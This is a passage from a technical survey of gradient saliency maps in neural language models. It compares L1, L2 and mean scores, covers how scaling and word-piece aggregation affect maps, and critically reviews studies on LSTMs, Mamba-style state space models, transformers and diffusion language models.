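The qualification about direction is important because changing a token normally changes the direction of $y$ as well as its length. The score also depends on how the network stores its final state. Liu and colleagues take $y$ after the last normalisation layer, which scales the state to a fixed length and then multiplies each component by a learned gain. One could merge these gains into $W$ without changing any prediction. The state would then always have the same length, and the Temperature Scope would be zero for every token. Merging the gains can also alter the Fisher Scope, though not the total sensitivity over all directions. These scores therefore depend on more than the network's predictions, but they may still be useful. In Liu and colleagues' ablation tests, they usually matched or beat the gradient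 of one logit.

### From a gradient to one number

Once the researcher has chosen an output, each token has a gradient with hundreds or thousands of entries. The usual score is its length, also called the L2 norm. The L1 norm, which Yin and Neubig use, adds up the absolute values of the entries, and some studies take the plain average. These rules can disagree even with only two entries:

| Input gradient | L2 norm | L1 norm | Mean of the entries |
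|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4) | 5 | 7 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The token with gradient (3, −4) ranks first under both norms and last under the mean. The other two tokens tie under the L2 norm, but the one with gradient (0.6, 0.8) ranks higher under the L1 norm.

Both norms measure the largest effect of a small change to the embedding, but under different limits on that change. For the L2 norm, the total length of the change is at most $\varepsilon$. For the L1 norm, every entry can move by up to $\varepsilon$, so the most effective change moves each entry by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its derivative's sign. For the gradient (3, −4), this means adding $\varepsilon$ to the first entry and subtracting $\varepsilon$ from the second, which raises the output by $7\varepsilon$.

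The L1 norm also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating (1, 0) can turn it into (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length but a larger L1 norm. A single entry of an embedding usually has no meaning of its own, so a score that changes under rotation is hard to justify, and the L2 norm seems the better default. With long embeddings the choice may matter little. If the 2,000 entries of each gradient resemble random draws from a bell curve, the L1 norm is about 36 times the L2 norm at every position, and the two norms rank the positions the same way. The rankings can differ when some gradients are concentrated in a few entries and others are spread over many.

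The mean is harder to justify because it is proportional to the effect of raising every entry of the embedding by the same amount, and there is no reason to single out that direction. Positive and negative derivatives cancel, so a token with a large gradient can score near zero. A negative mean is also not evidence that the token counts against the prediction. In the erasure tests of *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), the L2 norm mostly did better than the mean, though not for gradients of the loss. If the software takes absolute values before averaging, the result is the L1 norm divided by the number of entries, so the map differs from an L1 map only in scale.

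### What scaling removes

Raw gradient norms have no natural upper limit, so software usually rescales them before colouring the text. For example, dividing the scores 5, 1 and 1 by their maximum gives 1, 0.2 and 0.2, while dividing them by their sum gives 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. Both methods preserve the ranking of the tokens and the ratios between their scores.

Scaling removes the overall size of the scores. Scores of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01 produce the same two maps, although the output is 100 times less sensitive to every token. Even if a network barely responds to any of its input, the token it responds to most appears in the darkest colour after scaling. A prediction with a probability of 0.9998 can have a log-probability map as vivid as that of an uncertain one, because scaling cancels the factor $1-p_k$. A scaled map can therefore show which tokens have more effect than others on one output,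 but not which of two outputs is more sensitive to the text.

Leaving the scores unscaled doesn't make every comparison fair either. Eriksson and colleagues plotted the gradient norms of logits for 1,000 random photographs and found that larger logits clearly tended to have larger gradients, so the raw map for a likely word may be darker at every position than the map for an unlikely one. Liu and colleagues drop factors that all positions share, such as the weight of the direction $u_1$ in the Fisher Scope. This has no effect within a single map, but the factors differ between predictions, so comparing predictions requires putting them back.

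Gradient sizes are hard to compare between models because they depend on the units of the embeddings. Suppose a copy of a model stores every embedding at twice the length and halves it before use. The copy makes the same predictions, but its gradients are half as large, because a step of 0.01 in its embeddings equals a step of 0.005 in the original's. Scaling the maps removes this meaningless difference, but also any real difference in sensitivity. Comparing the models' actual sensitivity would require a common unit, such as a change equal to 1 per cent of each model's typical embedding length.

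When scores are divided by their sum, adding a token can lower another token's share even if that token's gradient stays the same. For example, if a fourth token with a score of 5 joins the scores 5, 1 and 1, the first token's share falls from 0.71 to 0.42. Shares therefore tend to be smaller in long texts, where the average over 1,000 tokens is necessarily 0.1 per cent. They also look like percentages of the prediction, but they aren't, because gradient norms don't add up to the output. Dividing by the maximum keeps the first token's score at 1 in this example, but a single extreme token can make all the others look pale.

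Printing the largest raw score beside a scaled map would keep the information that scaling removes. The caption should also name the output and the norm, in line with Sarpong and Commey's call for researchers to report their assumptions.

### Word pieces and generated text

Readers usually want scores for words, while the network may have received a word in pieces. Sarti and colleagues give the example of "Explanation", which a tokeniser might split into "Expl" and "anation". If the gradients for two such pieces are (3, −4) and (0.6, 0.8), the word can receive any of these scores:

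| How the pieces are combined | Score for the word |
|---|---|
| Add the gradients, then take the length | 4.8 |
| Take the lengths, then add them | 6 |
| Take the lengths, then average them | 3 |
| Take the lengths, then keep the larger | 5 |

A single-token word with a score of 4 would rank above this one if the researcher averages, and below it under the other three rules. Adding lengths favours words that the tokeniser splits, which tend to be rare or from languages with little training data. Averaging can hide one influential piece among several unimportant ones.

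It matters whether the gradients of a word's pieces are added before or after taking the length, because gradients can cancel. Adding them first measures how the output responds when all the pieces change by the same vector. Pieces with gradients (3, −4) and (−3, 4) would then give the word a score of 0, although the output is sensitive to each piece. Taking the lengths first avoids this and allows each piece to change in its own most effective direction. In an example by Sarti and colleagues, the software merges the word pieces first and then reduces the embedding entries to one score. For Turkish job titles of more than one token, they used only the first token's score, which is simple but ignores the other tokens.

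When a model generates text, each new token has its own map, so the scores form a table with a row for each input token and a column for each generated token. To find out which parts of a document affected a whole summary, a researcher has to combine the columns. Adding raw scores gives the most weight to generated tokens with large gradients. For example, if three input tokens score 5, 1 and 1 for one generated token and 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05 for the next, the totals are 5.01, 1.01 and 1.05, and the first input token dominates. Dividing each column by its sum before adding gives totals of 0.86, 0.29 and 0.86, so the first and third input tokens tie.

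It takes less computation to differentiate the log-probability of the whole generated text, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. With the text held fixed, this needs one backward pass instead of one for each generated token. However, it adds the gradients for the generated tokens before taking the length of their sum, so an input token may again receive a low score if its gradients for two generated tokens point in opposite directions.

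Neither method follows an influence that passes through the generated words. Sarti and colleagues show a translation of "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch in which the model wrongly wrote "zijn" ("his"). They computed scores with a variant that multiplies gradients by the embeddings. For "zijn", "teacher" scores only 0.03, while "leraar", the masculine Dutch word for a teacher that the model had just produced, scores 0.13. For "leraar", "teacher" scores 0.20. The English word may therefore have influenced the pronoun through the Dutch noun. The scores for "zijn" don't include this route, because the model receives "leraar" as a new input with its own embedding, and the backward pass stops there.

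## What have gradient maps shown about recurrent networks?

Graves used gradient maps to measure how much surrounding input affects the outputs of a recurrent handwriting recognition network. The input is the pen's position at each time step, so a single letter spans many steps. The network is bidirectional, so an output can depend on later strokes as well as earlier ones. For one output at step 300, the derivatives stay large for about 100 steps on either side. They are also larger for the pen's horizontal position than for its vertical one. Graves attributes this to the smaller variance of the horizontal position in the normalised data, and warns that larger derivatives do not mean the network uses horizontal position more.

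Another of Graves's maps is for the letter "i" in a word ending in "-ing". The output for "i" is most sensitive to the end of the word, possibly because an "n" and a "g" there make an "i" before them more likely. The map also has a spike at the end of the recording, where the writer went back to dot the "i". The writer added the dot well after the rest of the letter, so nearness can't explain this spike.

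Graves compared this network with one that received preprocessed features instead of raw pen positions. The preprocessing removes late strokes such as dots and describes the shape of the writing around each point. The second network's map has a smaller, more symmetrical region of high sensitivity. Graves also found that an ordinary bidirectional network, without LSTM cells, failed to learn the task from raw positions. This suggests that reading raw pen positions requires distant context, as the wide region in the first map also suggests.

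In a network trained to spot keywords in German speech, the output for "Donnerstag" (Thursday) is most sensitive to the first part of the word. This did not surprise Graves, because many other keywords, such as "Montag" and "Freitag", also end in "-tag". The explanations for the "i" and for "Donnerstag" are both plausible, but the maps alone can't confirm them. A direct test would be to delete the dot or replace the first part of "Donnerstag" and run the network again.

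### How long the state responds to a word

An output may depend on only part of what a network has stored. Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, therefore differentiated the network's state instead of its output. They trained an LSTM language model on 900,000 words of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Each embedding had 64 numbers and the memory cell had 256, so the derivatives of the state with respect to one earlier word form a matrix of 64 times 256 numbers. They averaged these matrices over all pairs of positions that were $\tau$ words apart and split the average into separate directions using singular value decomposition:

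$$\bar G_\tau = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

The average matrix maps a step along $v_i$ in the space of embeddings to a step $\sigma_i$ times as long along $u_i$ in the space of states. For example, under this matrix, moving a word's embedding by 0.01 along $v_1$ moves the state $\tau$ words later by $0.01\,\sigma_1$ along $u_1$. No step of the same length in another direction has a larger effect, so the singular value $\sigma_1$ measures the strongest influence that a word has on the state after that delay.

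The value of $\sigma_1$ fell sharply over about the first five words, but some influence remained after more than 20. The influence also narrowed to fewer directions. After 29 words, $\sigma_1$ made up 16 per cent of the sum of all singular values. In a second model, which used embeddings pretrained on a larger collection of text, it made up 50 per cent.

In a 2020 follow-up, *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models*, Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq rescaled the embeddings to have the same variance in every direction. Without rescaling, if training happens to place singular and plural nouns far apart, the gradient in that direction can be small even though the distinction matters to the model. Rescaling reversed one of their comparisons. Before it, $\sigma_1$ for the current word was 2.66 in the model that learned its own embeddings and 0.55 in the model with pre-trained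 ones. Afterward, the model with pre-trained embeddings had the larger values.

The ranking of word classes changed as well:

| Word class | $\sigma_1$, own embeddings (2018) | $\sigma_1$, pre-trained embeddings (2018) | Rank after rescaling, own embeddings (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 1.95 | 0.96 | 4th or 5th |
| Nouns | 1.66 | 0.42 | 1st or 2nd |
| Verbs | 1.65 | 0.48 | 1st or 2nd |
| Adjectives | 1.57 | 0.54 | 3rd |
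| Adverbs | 1.44 | 0.59 | 4th or 5th |
| Conjunctions and prepositions | 1.44 | 0.54 | lowest, with determiners |

Rescaling may not be the only reason the rankings differ, because Verwimp and colleagues also trained the 2020 models on longer stretches of text and fixed an error in preparing the data. They explained the high score of pronouns in 2018 by their effect on the form of the verb, and the high scores of nouns and verbs in 2020 by their central role in a sentence. Both explanations sound reasonable, but they explain different rankings, so it is only weak evidence for either ranking that it fits linguistic intuition.

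A test on artificial data is more convincing, because it was clear in advance how long the network had to remember each symbol. The sequences followed a pattern such as one A, fifteen Bs, one C, fifteen As, one D, fifteen Cs. To predict the run of As, the network has to retain the single A throughout the run of Bs. The trained LSTM made only 15 avoidable mistakes in 161,345 predictions, so it must have retained the A. The singular values for the single A fell in stages at multiples of 16 steps. They rose again as the run of As approached, and little influence was left after 32 steps, when the network no longer needed the A. A classifier could recover the A from the cell state until the run of As ended, and then its accuracy dropped to just above chance. The gradients of the state therefore agreed with a separate measure of memory in this small network.

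Verwimp and colleagues averaged the matrices over all occurrences of each word in real text and fitted the curve $\sigma_1 = a e^{-b\tau}$. The decay rate $b$ was 0.66 for "the" and 0.11 for "congressional". At these rates, the influence of "the" falls to about 0.1 per cent of its initial value after ten words, while that of "congressional" falls to about 33 per cent. Rare words generally influenced the state more strongly and for longer. Their explanation is that rare words tend to indicate what a text is about, which remains useful for longer than the grammatical information in a word like "the".

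Part of the difference may come from the averaging. If a word's effect on one number in the state is 0.5 in one sentence and −0.5 in another, the average is zero even though the word affected the state both times. "The" probably occurs thousands of times in the 70,000 words analysed, so its effects have many chances to cancel, while a rare word may occur only once or twice. The cancellation probably also grows with distance, because the words in between differ from sentence to sentence, and this would make the influence of common words seem to fade faster. Averaging the sizes of the matrices instead of the matrices would avoid the problem.

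State gradients can also track a single grammatical property. The difference between the average embeddings of singular and plural nouns gives a direction for grammatical number, and multiplying the average matrix by this direction shows how strongly number affects the state. The distinction between possessive nouns such as "japan's" and plain ones had almost 80 per cent of the largest possible effect at the current word, which makes sense because the rest of a noun phrase has to follow a possessive. The singular-plural distinction had a smaller effect, which faded gradually.

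$\sigma_1$ also decays at different rates in different networks. In an LSTM with random weights, it decayed exponentially, and training made the decay slower. In a simple recurrent network, it was practically zero for words more than 20 positions back. This network also predicted worse than the LSTM, with a test perplexity of 648 compared with 104. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.) But slower decay does not always go with better predictions. Verwimp and colleagues trained two LSTMs of the same size on 2 million and 100 million words of Wikipedia. The one trained on more data had a perplexity of 42 on the shared test set, compared with 112 for the other, yet its $\sigma_1$ decayed faster.

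### Predicting a word from its first letters

Madsen returned to the gradient of the output and used it to compare three kinds of recurrent unit on an autocomplete task. Madsen wanted a task in which both the earlier text and the latest letters would help, and whose outputs a person could judge. The network reads text one character at a time and predicts the whole current word at every character, starting from the space before the word. At that space, it can use only the earlier text. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a network's memory, because a network can do well by completing words that are already nearly spelled out.

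Madsen defined the connectivity between an input step $t$ and an output step $\tilde t$ as the length of the gradient:

$$\text{connectivity}(t, \tilde t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial a_k^{\tilde t}}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $x_t$ is the input character at step $t$, and $a_k^{\tilde t}$ is the logit at step $\tilde t$ for the correct word $k$. In Madsen's interactive figure, a reader can select any character and see its gradient saliency map, shown as green shading over the text, and each network's most likely suggestions.

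Madsen used text8, a collection of Wikipedia text reduced to lower-case letters and spaces, and divided it into passages of at most 200 characters. This limited the networks to about 35 words of context. Their output was one of roughly 16,000 frequent words. Madsen trained a GRU, an LSTM and a Nested LSTM, in which a second LSTM inside the first controls how the memory cell changes. Moniz and Krueger, who invented the Nested LSTM, intended this extra memory to help with long-range context. Each layer had 600 units, and training went through the data twice.

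| Network | Layers | Recurrent weights | Test cross-entropy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 2 | 4.3 million | 2.117 | 52.01% |
| LSTM | 2 | 5.8 million | 2.171 | 51.40% |
| Nested LSTM | 1, with two internal memories | 5.8 million | 2.495 | 47.10% |

Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigned to the correct word. The values correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 12 per cent for the GRU, 11 per cent for the LSTM and 8 per cent for the Nested LSTM. The GRU and the LSTM perform almost equally well on both measures. These results describe small networks from 2019. Each has about 14 million to 16 million weights in total, around a hundredth as many as a language model with 1.5 billion weights.

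One of the three words Madsen discusses in a short passage is "learning". After its first two characters, the Nested LSTM suggested only common words beginning with "l", and its map showed little connection to the earlier text. The GRU and the LSTM both suggested "learning". The GRU gave it a higher probability than the LSTM did, and the GRU's map showed a stronger connection to the earlier word "advanced".

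The word "grammar" occurs twice in the passage. The first time, all three networks needed at least four characters before they suggested it. The second time, the GRU needed only one, while the LSTM and the Nested LSTM again needed at least four. The suggestions alone, without any gradients, are therefore good evidence that the GRU used the earlier text. The comparison is not controlled, however, because the two occurrences differ in more than whether "grammar" has already appeared.

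When only the first character of "schools" was available, the GRU again seemed to use the earlier words better. The LSTM's map spread across almost the entire sentence, but the model's suggestions were far from correct and had little to do with the highlighted words. Madsen concludes that this LSTM is capable of long-term memorisation but not long-term contextual understanding.

### Does the "schools" map show memory without understanding?

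Gradient maps give fairly good evidence of memorisation. An early character can affect a later output only through the network's state, so a nonzero gradient means the state still carries some trace of that character. The map does not show how strong the trace is or how much of the character could be recovered from the state.

The strength is hard to judge because Madsen's article does not give the scale of the green shading. Madsen later released the display method as a software package, *textualheatmap*, and its documentation includes sample data from a GRU autocomplete model. The largest value for each output in that sample is exactly 1, which suggests that Madsen divided each map by its own maximum. The sample does not establish how the published figure was scaled, but if it was scaled the same way, the shading would not show how large the LSTM's gradients were compared with the GRU's.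 Suppose the LSTM's raw scores were 0.02 for every character, while the GRU's were 2 for the characters of one word and 0.1 for the rest. After scaling, the LSTM's whole sentence would be dark green and most of the GRU's would be almost white, although the GRU had the larger gradient at every character.

The conclusion about understanding has less support. Connectivity uses the logit of the correct word, so the LSTM's map shows which characters affected its score for "schools". The wrong suggestions have their own logits and maps, so it is not surprising if they had little to do with the highlighted text. Finding out what led the LSTM to a wrong suggestion would require differentiating the logit for that suggestion, or its difference from the logit for "schools".

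If the earlier sentence raised every logit by the same amount, the LSTM would be sensitive to that sentence, but this sensitivity could not help it choose a word. That would fit Madsen's description of memory without understanding. But a map of one logit can't distinguish this case from one in which the earlier words favoured "schools", but not by enough to make it a top suggestion.

A wrong guess from one letter is weak evidence about what a network can do. Many words begin with "s", so even a sensible reader might not have guessed "schools". The same LSTM did suggest "learning" after two characters, possibly because of the earlier text, though "learning" is also a fairly common word. A safer conclusion is that the LSTM used the context less well than the GRU did in this passage.

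### Accuracy by number of letters seen

Madsen's maps suggested that the networks relied on earlier words at the start of a word and switched to that word's letters as they became available. Madsen then checked this without gradients by measuring accuracy according to how many letters of the word the network had already seen, starting from zero. A prediction counted as correct if the word was among the top one, two or three suggestions.

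The GRU did better when the network had to depend on earlier text, and the LSTM did better when it could use the letters of the word itself. This helps to explain why their overall accuracies differ by only 0.6 percentage points. The comparison is also much more credible because these results come from the test data as a whole and not from one chosen passage. But they don't confirm any particular map, because the GRU could be better at using earlier text even if the gradient picked out the wrong words in it. Madsen tested the faithfulness of such maps only in later work.

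The check also does not separate distant context from recent context. A network that has just read "united" can guess "states" from that one word, and this would count as a success before the network had seen any letters of "states". Measuring the use of distant text requires changing or removing it. Khandelwal and colleagues, cited by Verwimp and colleagues, dropped, shuffled or replaced earlier words and found that a language model used about 200 words of context on average, which is more than Madsen's passages contained.

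Madsen warns that the maps allow comparisons only on the same data and for a specific example, and that the Nested LSTM's weak performance may not carry over to other datasets or hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers). Madsen also expects the GRU's advantage to depend heavily on these settings and on the task. The language models of Verwimp and colleagues support this caution. Their GRU's state lost its sensitivity to earlier words slightly more slowly than the LSTM's, but the GRU predicted slightly worse, with a test perplexity of 108 against 104. The ranking of two of their LSTMs also depended on the length of the text stretches used in training. With stretches of 200 words, the LSTM with pre-trained embeddings had a lower perplexity than the one that learned its own (95.7 against 103.8), but with stretches of 50 words it had a higher one (101.3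 against 95.9).

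## What have gradient maps shown about transformers and state space models?

State space models carry text forward in a state of fixed size, as recurrent networks do, and their gradients can also fade with distance. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved this for a broad class of these models and measured it in Mamba. Their influence score is the absolute derivative of the output at step $t$ with respect to the input at step $s$, which equals the gradient norm when each input and output is a single number.

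### Exponential decay in state space layers

The proof concerns a single layer of the form

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, b_t(x_t), \qquad y_t = c_t(h_t)$$

Here $b_t$ turns the input into new content for the state, $\Delta_t$ sets how strongly that content enters, and $c_t$ computes the output from the state. $A_t$ gives each number in the state its own retention factor, which must lie strictly between 0 and 1. If $A_{\max}$ is the largest of these factors at any step, then

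$$\left| \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s} \right| \le C\, A_{\max}^{\,t-s}$$

where $C$ does not depend on the two positions.

An input affects later states by adding its own content and, in models such as Mamba, by changing the retention factors at its own step, which determine how much older content is kept. Later steps multiply both effects by their own retention factors, so the effects shrink exponentially, as in a recurrent network whose Jacobians all have norms below 1. The other derivatives in the chain are bounded because the functions are smooth and the inputs stay within a limited range, and $C$ accounts for these bounds.

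The theorem applies to Mamba, its predecessor S4 and RWKV, among others. It doesn't apply to plain linear attention, in which the retention factor is always 1. The rate of decay depends on $A_{\max}$. If $A_{\max}$ is 0.99, the exponential term falls to about 0.00004 after 1,000 tokens, but at 0.9999 it is still 0.90. The bound holds for every permitted input, so it can limit the effect of large changes as well as small ones, but it limits very little when the exponential term is still close to 1.

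Stacking layers slows the decay. With two layers, a change can travel part of the distance in the first layer and the rest in the second. There are $t-s+1$ ways to divide the distance, so the bound becomes proportional to $(t-s+1)A_{\max}^{\,t-s}$. The exponential term still dominates over long distances, but the extra factor partly offsets it over moderate ones. This fits one of Wang and colleagues' training experiments, in which deeper Mamba models with contexts of 8,192 tokens predicted text better than shallower ones of similar size, although the gains levelled off at around 32 to 48 layers.

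Wang and colleagues measured influence scores in Mamba models of several sizes and found that the scores decayed roughly exponentially with distance. This happened both before and during training, and they concluded that the architecture causes the decay, not just the training text. The result from untrained models supports them, but the theorem doesn't determine the rate of decay. Training could have slowed the decay, as it did in the LSTMs of Verwimp and colleagues, but training on ordinary text may do little to slow it because recent words are usually the most useful.

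Wang and colleagues also compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, at sizes of about 150 million and 1.4 billion weights. Pythia's scores for the last output were high at both ends of the text and low in the middle, while Mamba's were concentrated on the most recent tokens. Within the nearest 128 tokens, Mamba's scores fell exponentially with distance relative to Pythia's.

### Does behaviour fade with distance too?

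To test whether models also use distant text less, Wang and colleagues planted a false sentence, such as "The capital of France is Madrid", in a long document and then asked for the capital of France. A model that answers "Madrid" has almost certainly used the document. Mistral-7B, a transformer, gave the planted answer about equally often wherever the sentence was. Mamba-Codestral-7B gave it more often when the sentence was near the end than when it was near the beginning. This fits the gradients, but the two models also differ in their training, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

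In a second test, Wang and colleagues turned small photographs from ten classes into sequences of 1,024 pixels. They trained small three-layer models to classify each photograph from a token at the end of its sequence, then replaced 32 of the pixels with random noise. The table gives the accuracy; guessing would score about 0.1.

| Model | No noise | First 32 pixels | 32 pixels in the middle | Last 32 pixels |
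|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.126 |
| RWKV | 0.474 | 0.466 | 0.405 | 0.150 |
| H3, another state space model | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0.603 | 0.569 |
| Transformer | 0.580 | 0.447 | 0.498 | 0.535 |

Noise at the end of the input left Mamba almost unable to classify the photographs, while noise at the beginning had little effect. However, the last 32 pixels are only the bottom row of the picture, and losing one row can't remove most of the evidence for its class. The noise itself must have disrupted Mamba's state shortly before the model produced its answer. The test is therefore better evidence that Mamba is sensitive to strange recent inputs than that it relies on the information in recent inputs.

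Noise in the middle lowered Mamba's accuracy by 0.159, about ten times the drop from noise at the beginning (0.016), even though the middle is at least 480 tokens from the end. The middle of a photograph usually shows the object, so the pixels' content probably mattered as well as their distance from the end. H3 was robust to noise at the end, although Wang and colleagues count it among the locally biased models, so exponential decay alone doesn't make a model as fragile as Mamba was here.

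Changing the decay gives more direct evidence of its effect. Wang and colleagues trained two-layer Mamba models to recall values from a list of pairs, with one retention factor in each channel fixed at 1 so that one number in the channel's state never faded. With 256 pairs, this raised accuracy from 36 to 56 per cent, while doubling the number of layers without fixing a factor gave only 34 per cent. The decay therefore caused at least some of the forgetting in these small models.

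A decaying state can still preserve the beginning of a text. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", and asked it to complete one of them. It was most accurate for statements at the beginning and end of the list. To find out how the model retained the first statement, they multiplied each channel's retention factors over the whole list. In some channels, most of the state would keep at least 70 per cent of its early content. When they set these channels' factors to zero at the first statement, the model's recall of that statement dropped sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect.

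These results are compatible with the theorem. To keep 70 per cent of its content over 500 tokens, a channel needs an average retention factor of about 0.9993, just below 1. A score that combines thousands of channels may fall steeply even though a few of them preserve what the model needs. Airlangga and colleagues also found that starting one layer's state from random values instead of zeros improved recall of the middle of the list. Part of the first statement's advantage may therefore come from entering an empty state.

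Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, also found a strong bias toward recent tokens in three Mamba models. Like Wang and colleagues, they call their measure an influence score, but they compute it from the matrices of the state update, without backpropagation, and it adds up a token's effect on all later outputs. The two papers' scores are therefore not comparable.

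In hybrid models, the recurrent layers may not need to retain much information from distant text. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, trained small models that alternate full attention with layers that need less computation, such as Mamba-2. They then found that limiting the Mamba-2 layers' reach to about 2,048 tokens hardly affected predictions in long documents, while the same limit on the attention layers made predictions much worse. This is good evidence that the recurrent layers contributed little distant information, but it doesn't show that they were incapable of doing so, because the attention layers could already provide it.

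### Translation and time series

Transformers have no retention factor that makes their gradients shrink with distance, so their maps can highlight text far from the prediction. Liu and colleagues used their Jacobian Scopes to study such maps in LLaMA-3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights.

In one case, the larger model translated lines from Dante's *Inferno* into English. Liu and colleagues used the Fisher Scope, which scores each token's effect on the whole set of predicted probabilities. When the model predicted "world", the scores were concentrated mostly on "mondo", the Italian word for it. For "priegoti ch'a la mente altrui mi rechi" ("I pray thee to bring me to another's mind"), the model was much less certain, and the scores were spread over several Italian words. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model translates word by word where it can and phrase by phrase where the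 two languages differ in structure.

The conclusion is plausible, but the second map has another possible explanation. The model's most likely next words belonged to different ways of phrasing the line, and each may depend on a different Italian word. A map of a score for the whole prediction could combine these links and look like a response to the phrase. Separate maps for the likely English words would help distinguish the two explanations.

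Another map links the prediction "liberal" to "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South", which Liu and colleagues present as possible evidence of political bias. A gradient norm has no sign, so the map can't show whether "Columbia" made "liberal" more or less likely. Replacing "Columbia" with another university would show this directly.

Liu and colleagues gave the smaller model time series written as two-digit numbers separated by commas and asked it to continue them. They used the Temperature Scope to score each number's effect on the model's confidence in its forecast. Their main example is the Lorenz system, a simple model of the atmosphere whose values swing irregularly and never repeat exactly. In both this series and a second chaotic one, the highest scores fell on earlier stretches that resembled the last few values before the forecast. This fits a recent conjecture that language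 models forecast by finding the closest earlier match and copying what came next.

Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, has no real patterns to match, and its scores generally rose towards the end of the series. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early numbers are less useful because the walk moves away from its earlier range. They tested this by adding a steady drift to the Lorenz series, and the scores for its early part fell. The scores for the random walks still had irregular peaks and dips, which Liu and colleagues attribute to chance resemblances. In one walk, a sudden drop around position 100 resembled another just before the forecast.

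The drift experiment is useful because it changes only one property of the series. The evidence for copying is weaker. A direct test would change the numbers that followed the matching stretch and check whether the forecast changed with them. The map also depends on the choice of score. For the same Lorenz series, the Fisher Scope gave the early numbers less weight, and the gradient of a single number's logit produced a third map. Liu and colleagues prefer the Temperature Scope here partly because its maps are easier to interpret, but that is a reason to find the maps plausible, not faithful. However, all three scores did better than chance in separate ablation tests on text.

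### Attention sinks

In the maps for Brownian motion, the scores are also raised at the very beginning, where the numbers should matter least. The wandering of the series can't explain this. Liu and colleagues attribute it to attention sinks, early tokens that receive a large share of a transformer's attention regardless of their meaning.

The usual explanation for attention sinks starts with the softmax, which makes the attention weights at each position add up to 1. An attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer) must therefore put weight somewhere, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. That weight tends to go to the first tokens because every later position can attend to them. A change to the first embedding can then affect many heads at once, and it may also change how much attention that position receives. The output can therefore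 be sensitive to the first token even if the token's meaning is irrelevant.

Liu and colleagues found some evidence that the high early scores don't depend on meaning. They shrank all of a sentence's embeddings to about 1 per cent of their normal size, which left the model with an almost blank input. The gradient norms were still overwhelmingly concentrated on the first positions and fell roughly exponentially after them. This supports an architectural cause, but such an input is very different from normal text. They also didn't test whether the high scores disappeared when the attention sinks were removed.

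Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their transformer's sensitivity to noise in the first 32 pixels. If useful information collects at early positions, noise there would do more damage than noise at the end. The first positions would then matter to the output after all, though not necessarily because of the pixels originally there.

An attention sink doesn't always produce a peak in a gradient map. *TokenSeek* (2026) compared attention and gradient scores in six texts of 126 to 1,067 tokens. The attention scores were highest near the beginning of every text, while the gradient scores were higher later, especially in the model's response. Those gradients came from the training loss, which covers many predicted tokens. The tokens just before a prediction usually affect it strongly, so their effect may have outweighed the sink's.

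### When gradients and accuracy disagree

Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Masks Can Be Distracting*, measured accuracy and gradients at different positions in the text. They studied two masked diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and two ordinary autoregressive models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Masked diffusion models start with placeholders called mask tokens and fill them in using the text on both sides, while autoregressive models write from left to right.

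The models had to infer a rule, such as choosing the adjective from three words, from examples. Each prompt contained 10 relevant examples and 40 distractors that followed a different rule about numbers. For the accuracy test, Piskorz and colleagues kept the relevant examples in one block and moved it through the prompt. The diffusion models were most accurate when the block came immediately before the question, and steadily less accurate as it moved further away.

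For the gradient test, they computed the L2 norm of the gradient of the predicted answer's logit with respect to each input token. This time they mixed the relevant examples and distractors at random, using 30 different orderings. The average scores formed a U shape in all the models, high at the beginning and end and lower in the middle, though the curve was flatter for the diffusion models. The accuracy test showed that the diffusion models made better use of examples in the middle than at the beginning, even though their gradients were larger at the beginning.

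Part of the mismatch comes from how the two tests were designed. In the gradient test, four out of five examples were distractors, so the score for each position mostly measures sensitivity to irrelevant text, while the accuracy test measures how well a model uses relevant text. A model could be sensitive to whatever comes first without learning anything useful from it. Separate curves for relevant examples and distractors, or gradients from the same prompts as the accuracy test, would make the comparison fairer.

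The scaling may also exaggerate the U shape. Piskorz and colleagues subtracted the lowest score and divided by the range, so the scaled scores run from 0 to 1. Raw scores of 1.02, 1.00 and 1.04 would become 0.5, 0 and 1, which looks like a deep dip even though the raw scores differ by at most 4 per cent.

Researchers often attribute the advantage of early text to the rule that each token can attend only to earlier ones, which gives the first token the most routes to the output. That rule can't be the only cause of high early gradients, because LLaDA also has them, and its developers trained it from scratch with attention that works in both directions. When Piskorz and colleagues put the question at the beginning of the prompt, the scores were highest near the question and the U shape disappeared.

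Two other results show a similar gap between sensitivity and performance. LLaDA-MoE-Base, a related model trained on longer texts, was about equally accurate wherever the relevant examples were, yet its gradient scores were clearly higher at both ends of the input. And when Piskorz and colleagues added 50 mask tokens, the average scaled score of a mask was 0.282 in Dream's base model and 0.234 in LLaDA's, compared with 0.005 for other tokens in both. Despite these similar scores, adding masks lowered the accuracy of LLaDA's base model by up to 23 percentage points and that of Dream's by about 6. The masks may have changed Dream's logits without changing which answer ranked first. Or Dream may have been less sensitive overall, which the scaling would have hidden.

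### Long documents and chains of reasoning

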